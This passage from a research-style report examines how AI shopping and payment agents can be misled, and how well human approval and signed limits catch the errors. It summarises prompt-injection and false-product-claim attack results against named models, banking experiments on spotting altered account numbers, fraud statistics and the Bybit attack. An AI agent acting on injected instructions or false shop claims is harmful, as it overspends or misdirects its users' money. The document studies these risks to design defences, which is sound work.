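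The Gray Swan attacks test whether instructions hidden in a document or web page can make an agent take a harmful action, such as stealing data or making a payment. A false claim about stock contains no instruction, so a model that has learned to ignore hidden instructions may still believe it. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks in tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, but the selection attack fooled it in 41.1% of trials. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed an explicit instruction to favour a product in 7 of 90 scenarios and acted on a false factual claim in 9 of 32. The two sets of scenarios differed, so that comparison is rough.

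A low attack success rate in a system card is therefore evidence that a model resists hidden instructions, but much weaker evidence that it resists false product claims. The makers of AP2 also can't count on every shopping company to choose a resistant model. Louck and colleagues found that neither a model's price nor its general ability reliably predicted resistance, so a company would have to test for it directly.

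### Data from real purchases

In all these studies, researchers chose the attacks and, for the most part, the products and prices, so the results can't show how often real shops would try to mislead agents or how much users would overpay as a result.

A company that runs shopping agents could test how well signed limits protect users from a misled agent by keeping detailed records for a random sample of purchases. Each record would need the signed limit, the price paid, and every product the agent had seen, with the shop's descriptions at the time. The mandates alone wouldn't be enough because they don't show which products the agent passed over. Investigators could then check the shop's claims against its stock records and calculate how much more the user paid than the cheapest suitable product cost. They would also have to ask users which product they preferred, since some would have wanted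 the more expensive one anyway.

Investigators could also look at prices. If shops were exploiting loose limits, prices might cluster just below those limits. Some clustering would be innocent, since a user who has seen a $95 pair may well set a limit of $100. Investigators would therefore need to compare purchases from shops that had made false claims with similar purchases from shops that hadn't.

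An experiment could show how tight the limits should be. With users' consent, the company could randomly set some limits at 10% above the lowest current price and others at 50% above it. If the tighter limits saved users an average of $3 per purchase but made one purchase in ten fail, many people would probably prefer the looser ones. If they saved $20 and few purchases failed, the company would have a good reason to make the tighter limits the default. The company should also compare agents with people who shop for themselves, because shops mislead people too.

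## Whether people notice changed details

The user who overpaid for the $80 camera had seen the higher ceiling on the display before she signed. A mandate, a bank's confirmation message or an agent's request for permission protects the user only if she notices what is wrong with it. Researchers have been testing how well people notice changed details since the 2000s, mostly with account numbers.

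### Account numbers in a text message

AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues (2008) built a simulated online bank for *An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization* and had 92 people act as its customers. For each payment, the bank sent a text message with a code and the account number it had received. Participants were supposed to copy the code into the web page only if the number matched the account they wanted to pay. In some payments the researchers changed the number, as malware in a browser would.

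*Human error puts online banking security at risk* (2007), the university's announcement of the results, describes an "obvious" attack that changed five or more digits and a "stealthy" one that changed a single digit. The obvious attacks succeeded 21% of the time and the stealthy ones 61%. (A later summary by three of the researchers describes the obvious attack as changing half of the eight digits.)

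The 21% figure is a better guide to ordinary theft, because a thief usually has to use whatever account he can get. If account numbers were random, a thief's eight-digit number would differ from the real payee's in about seven places on average, and in exactly one place about once in 1.4 million tries.

Alhanahnah and Chadwick (2016), in *Boosting usability for Protecting Online Banking Applications Against APTs*, tested whether people are more likely to notice changed payment details if they hear the details as well as see them. They simulated a small device that displays each payment and has buttons to accept or decline it. One version also read the account number and amount aloud. Ten master's students, who thought they were only judging how easy the devices were to use, entered five payments from a printed sheet with each version. The bank's server changed one digit of one account number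 in each set of five.

In a larger trial, people recruited online for small payments each received one version of the device. This time, the alterations ranged from one digit to the whole account number.

| Trial | People | Digits changed | Changes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text message | 92 | Half or more | 21% |
| Text message | 92 | One | 61% |
| Students, display only | 10 | One | 70% |
| Students, display and speech | The same 10 | One | 40% |
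| Online, display only | 192 | One or more | 88% |
| Online, display and speech | 221 | One or more | 67% |

Speech seems to help, but neither trial is strong evidence of how much. All ten students used the silent device first, so those who spotted the wrong number may have been more suspicious when they used the speaking one. In the online trial, speech improved detection for every number of altered digits except the only one used in the student trial.

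The online participants also had little reason to be careful. Alhanahnah and Chadwick received 2,249 submissions and kept only 413, mostly because people had entered payments wrongly, left some out or declined everything to finish quickly. They suspect that many of the remaining participants accepted all five payments without looking. A customer with her own money at stake might do better than 12%. But somebody who has confirmed 500 correct payments in a row may be less attentive than a volunteer in a half-hour experiment.

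Three members of the original team concluded that people shouldn't have to make the comparison. In *Display Security for Online Transactions*, Alzomai, Alfayyadh and Jøsang (2010) proposed that the customer photograph the payment page with her phone, and that software on the phone compare the account number in the photograph with the one in the bank's message. When 12 people tried this, the software produced usable text in 49 of 60 attempts. The method catches malware that shows the customer the right account while sending the bank a different one. If the malware also shows the thief's account on the page, the photograph matches the message, and the customer has to notice the change herself.

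Alhanahnah and Chadwick recommended a competitor's handheld reader, which German banks were issuing, over their own product. Customers had to retype some of the payment details into the reader, so a careless mistake would stop the payment, whereas pressing an "accept" button without checking would send the money to the thief.

### Details that people see but don't understand

Typing in the details helps only if the customer knows what she is typing. In *Optimised to Fail*, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2009) took apart the card readers that two British banks had given their customers. They ran no user trial and so report no detection rate, but they explain how a customer could follow her bank's instructions and still approve the wrong payment.

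NatWest's website gave the customer an eight-digit number to type into the reader. The first four digits were random, and the last four were supposed to match the end of the payee's account number. The customer had to know this and check that the digits matched. The code didn't cover the amount, so even a careful customer couldn't have used the reader to detect a change from £50 to £5,000.

Barclays had customers type in the payee's account number and the amount, which is safer. But the card reader showed only "REF:" as the prompt for the account number. A customer who thinks this means a reference number has no reason to object when a fake bank page supplies one. Drimer and colleagues thought it likely that criminals could talk customers into entering fraudulent details. They preferred a German version that displayed the words "account number" and included the type of prompt when calculating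 the code, so that a code produced for one purpose wouldn't work for another.

These devices were from 2009, and banks may have improved them since. But agents' requests can have the same fault. For example, a request to approve "vendor update 4471" might be accurate but not show the firm's owner where her money will go.

### Fraud in the payment records

Payment records cover far more people than any experiment. Payment fraud in the European Economic Area (EEA) rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024, according to the announcement of a joint fraud report with the European Central Bank (ECB) (EBA, 2025). The 2024 total was about 0.002% of the value of all payments.

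For cards, the figures seem to support strong customer authentication. According to the ECB, card payments within the EEA made without it in 2024 had twice the fraud rate of those made with it. But for credit transfers (payments from one bank account to another), the authenticated payments had the higher fraud rate.

Banks skip authentication mainly for transfers that thieves can't easily exploit, such as those between a customer's own accounts or through a company's secure payment system. A higher fraud rate among authenticated transfers therefore doesn't show that authentication causes fraud. Suppose, for illustration, that risky transfers would have 40 frauds per million without authentication and 20 with it, while safe transfers have one per million without it. A bank that authenticates only the risky transfers will record 20 frauds per million among authenticated transfers and one per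 million among the rest, even though authentication has halved fraud among the risky ones.

The card figures have the same problem, though less obviously. Payments with and without authentication go to different shops and are for different amounts, and thieves can choose payments they expect nobody to check. Authentication probably reduces card fraud, and both institutions think so, but the factor of two doesn't measure the size of the reduction.

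The records are more useful for showing how thieves now operate. The report divides fraudulent credit transfers into three main types:

- The fraudster issues the order himself, for example with stolen credentials.
- The fraudster modifies an order that the customer has placed.
- The fraudster manipulates the customer into making the payment, which is authorised push payment fraud.

Fraudulent credit transfers totaled €2.5 billion in 2024. Deceived customers sent 74% of that money themselves (about €1.85 billion), up from 65% in 2023. Orders that fraudsters had modified made up only 1% or 2% (about €25 million to €50 million).

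Dynamic linking was designed to catch changes to a payment order, so the small share could mean the rule works. It could also mean few thieves would have tried this attack anyway, since a telephone call is easier to arrange than malware. The published records can't distinguish between these explanations because they begin in 2022, after the rule took effect. They also count only successful frauds. To work out how often customers notice a changed account number, a bank would also need to know how many changed payments its customers refused.

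Britain has a similar problem with deceived customers. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, recorded about £1.17 billion in payment fraud losses in 2024. Of that, £450.7 million (38%) was authorised push payment fraud, in which fraudsters trick customers into sending the money themselves. The equivalent share for the EEA, counting cards as well as transfers, was a little under half.

The screen showed most of these customers the account they meant to pay, but they were wrong about who owned it or why they were paying, so a clearer display wouldn't have helped. Having their own money at stake doesn't seem to be enough to protect customers either, since they bore about 85% of the losses from fraudulent credit transfers in 2024.

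An agent could be deceived in the same way and then pass the deception on. If a fraudulent email convinces the invoice agent that Harlow Print has changed banks, the agent may ask the owner to approve "£640 to Harlow Print, new account", and she could read the request carefully and still approve it.

### When the screen itself is false

Sometimes careful reading can't help because the details on the screen are not the ones the person is approving. In 2012, criminals used the Eurograbber malware to steal more than €36 million from 30,000 bank customers in Europe, even though the customers' banks were already sending confirmation codes by text message. Alhanahnah and Chadwick recount that the malware on a customer's computer prompted her for details of her phone, supposedly to install security software, and used them to infect the phone too. It then created payments and intercepted the codes,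 so she never saw a message to check.

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, even though the employees who approved the transfer had information they could check. The wallet required several employees to sign each transaction, which they did using a web page run by Safe, a company that makes wallet software. Forensic investigators hired by Bybit found that attackers had inserted malicious code into that page and set it to act only on Bybit's transactions.

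The signers thought they were approving a routine transfer between Bybit's own wallets because the page displayed one. The transaction they signed replaced the software that controlled the wallet and gave the attackers control of its contents. About two minutes after it went through, the attackers removed their code from the page.

The signers and their keys were genuine, so identity authentication would have passed, and the approval was cryptographically valid. Like the browser malware Schneier wrote about, the malicious code relied on people sending something different from what they saw. The signers' separate hardware devices received the real transaction, but such devices often display a contract call as technical data that few people can interpret.

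Requiring several signatures also gave less protection than it appeared to. Suppose each signer has a 21% chance of missing an altered transaction, as in the text message experiment. If three signers check independently, the chance that all of them miss it is

$$0.21^3 \approx 0.9\%$$

If all three signers rely on the same false page, they are likely to make the same mistake, and the third signature adds very little protection. A company benefits from having several signers only if at least one of them decodes the transaction on a separate system and sees it described in plain terms. The trusted surface in Google's Agent Payments Protocol could fail in the same way if attackers took control of it.

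### Approving an agent's requests

Agents ask for approval much more often than banks do, especially when they write software. In early 2026, Anthropic published usage figures for its programming agent, Claude Code, which can ask for permission before changing a file or running a command. Users approved 93% of these requests. New users let the agent work without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%.

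We can't tell from a 93% approval rate alone whether the rejected 7% included the dangerous requests. The rate might be exactly right if 93% of the requests were good. But someone who rejected 7% of requests at random would have the same approval rate and would catch only about 7% of the bad ones.

Users who switch off approval may still be paying attention. Experienced users in Anthropic's data interrupted the agent more often than new ones, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Some of them may have been watching the work and stepping in when it went wrong. That can be a sensible way to supervise work on a program, which the user can test and repair, but it is a poor way to supervise payments, because the user may interrupt only after the money has gone.

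To measure how many wrong requests people catch, researchers have to plant some, as they did in the banking experiments. Catching them was probably easier in those experiments than it would be with an agent. The students had the correct account numbers on a sheet of paper, and an ordinary bank customer has just typed the number herself. But the owner of the small firm has never seen the account number on the £640 invoice, because she left the invoice to the agent. She has nothing to compare the number with unless she opens her supplier records.

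The system could check for changed details on the owner's behalf. A request might read, "Harlow Print's invoice gives an account you have never paid. Your records show a different one." Software can establish both facts without a language model if the records have been kept accurate. The owner then only has to decide what to do about a discrepancy, rather than spot it in an eight-digit number.

### Asking only about unusual or costly actions

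NIST warns about people who click "allow" without thinking. An obvious remedy is to ask them less often. An agent could pay known suppliers their usual amounts without asking, and request approval only for a new account, an unusually large payment or an action it can't undo.

Whether this catches more bad actions depends on the filter as well as the person. Let $r_a$ be the share of bad actions that a person catches when the agent asks about everything, and $r_s$ the share she catches when it asks about only a few. If the filter picks out a share $c$ of the bad actions, asking selectively catches more of them when

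$$c\,r_s > r_a$$

Suppose a user catches 30% of bad actions when asked about every action and 75% when asked rarely. A filter that chooses which actions to ask her about must then flag more than 40% of the bad ones to do better than asking about everything. If it flags 60%, she sees 60 of every 100 bad actions and catches 45 of them. The 40 that the filter doesn't flag go through without anyone looking at them.

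Some evidence suggests that people respond to fewer, more specific warnings. Alhanahnah and Chadwick cite a large study of web browsers in which users clicked through a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's, so they usually stopped when warned. But they clicked through a third of Firefox's warnings about insecure connections, and none of these figures compares responses to the same warning at different frequencies. Alzomai and colleagues argue that repeated checking leads to apathy, but the published detection rates don't show how quickly attention falls.

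European banks already use filters of this kind to decide when to skip strong authentication, with mixed results. In 2024, online and other remote card payments that banks' software had rated low-risk had a fraud rate of 0.08% to 0.09%, close to the 0.091% for remote card payments overall. That may be acceptable, because customers were spared a check and fraud was no higher than average. But for electronic money, such as a prepaid balance, the low-risk group had a fraud rate of 0.142%, compared with 0.020% for all remote payments. The ECB and EBA suggest that fraudsters may target payments covered by common exemptions.

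A customer can use strong authentication once to put a payee on a trusted list and then pay that payee without it. Remote card payments made this way had a low fraud rate, of 0.02% to 0.03%, but credit transfers to trusted payees had a higher fraud rate than credit transfers in general. Companies' large and very safe transfers pull down the general rate, which may explain part of the difference. Fraudsters may also be persuading customers to add them to the list, in which case every later payment to them can go through without strong authentication.

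A filter based only on invoice amount would be easy to evade. A fraudster who wanted £3,000 could send five invoices for £600, each below the firm's limit. A filter that flags new accounts would catch all five. It would also flag honest suppliers who had changed banks, but these cases should be rare enough for the owner to spend a few minutes on each.

If requests are rare, the system can also ask more of the owner. Instead of showing her an account number and an "approve" button, it could ask her to telephone the supplier and type in the account number she hears. As with the German card reader, carelessness would then delay a payment instead of completing a fraud. This would be intolerable for 20 invoices a month but reasonable for one. It fails if she takes the supplier's telephone number from the fraudulent invoice, so the request would have to tell her where else to find it.

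Asking users to approve only some actions therefore looks better than asking them to approve everything, at least for payments, where software can recognise a new payee. The case is weaker for actions such as sending email, because a seriously damaging message can look routine to a filter.

### A trial with planted errors

A company that runs agents for small firms could test this directly. It would randomly assign consenting firms to one of three arrangements:

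- The agent asks for approval of every payment.
- The agent asks only about new accounts, large amounts and actions it can't undo.
- The agent asks about the same selected actions, but the owner has to type in the payee's account number from an independent source.

The company would occasionally plant a wrong payment and ensure that no money left the account even if the owner approved it. Some planted payments should contain a changed account number, and others should rest on a false story, such as a supplier's supposed move to a new bank. Some also have to look routine enough for the filter to miss, because planting only errors that the filter was bound to flag would test the owner's attention but not reveal the filter's mistakes.

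The errors should also be rare. In the Kent students' trial, one payment in five was wrong, whereas about one credit transfer in 50,000 in the EEA was fraudulent in 2024. The company couldn't wait for an error that rare to occur in a trial, but it could plant one per firm after a few months of ordinary use, once the owner has formed a habit. To tell a 40% detection rate from a 50% one reliably, the company would need roughly 390 firms in each arrangement.

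The main result would be the share of planted payments, including those the filter never flagged, that each arrangement stopped. The company should count firms that turned off approval partway through as part of their original group, because an arrangement that drives people to switch it off has failed for them. It should also record how many honest payments the owners refused or delayed and how long they spent on approvals. If the second arrangement stopped as many wrong payments as the first with a tenth of the requests, few owners would have a reason to keep approving every payment. If it stopped far fewer, the filter would need to improve before anyone relied on it.
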